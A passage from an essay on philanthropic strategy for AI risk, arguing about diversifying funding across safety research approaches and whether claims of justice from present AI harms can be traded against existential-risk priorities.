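Critics call the comparison with investing misleading. An investor diversifies to avoid ruin and accepts a lower average return in exchange. A donor who wants to prevent a disaster, they argue, has no reason to prefer a safe, mediocre result and should put everything into the approach most likely to work.

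But diversification can also raise the chance of success. Suppose there is a 30% chance that only experiments on current models can work, and a 20% chance that only a theoretical approach can. If five teams are enough to develop each, putting ten teams on experiments gives a 30% chance of success, while putting five on each gives a 50% chance. But if an approach needs all ten teams, the critics are right, because splitting the teams achieves nothing.

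A donor who funded only the topics rated most promising in O'Brien's survey would pay for testing and monitoring and almost no theory. Following Krakovna would instead mean looking for topics on which the experts disagreed. They disagreed most about designing AI systems whose safety people can prove mathematically, a topic that ranked 45th for promise even though some experts rated it very highly. Conference papers on the theory of ideal agents have become rare, so theoretical research may need more support now than it did in 2017.

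### Is justice something to trade?

All these approaches assume that a donor can weigh one harm against another. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records ethics researchers' complaint about money for existential risk, which is partly that it distracts from present harms. But critics also have a deeper objection, which would apply even if the calculations favoured existential risk. If a biased program wrongly cuts off a woman's benefits, she has a claim against the people responsible. A court wouldn't dismiss her case just because the compensation could do more good funding a laboratory, and critics ask why donors should set her claim aside for that reason.

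If no claim of justice can be traded off against another, a donor who can afford only one audit has no way to choose between auditing a benefits system and auditing a hiring program. People who would die in a future disaster arguably have a claim to protection too, so an appeal to justice doesn't automatically put present harms first.

A donor could reasonably treat justice as a minimum, setting aside a fixed sum for people whom AI has wronged and using expected value to divide only the rest. In the example where catastrophic risk has a weight of 200, guaranteeing ethics £8m instead of £4.3m reduces the total good by only about 2%. If the weight were 2,000, the same guarantee would reduce it by about a third. A minimum therefore sacrifices little good unless the donor is already convinced that catastrophic risk matters vastly more than everything else.

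Who owes the money also matters. The woman's claim is against the agency that cut off her benefits and perhaps the company that sold the program, not against an uninvolved foundation. A foundation that pays for the audit may relieve them of a cost they ought to bear, and it could do more for her by paying for a lawyer.
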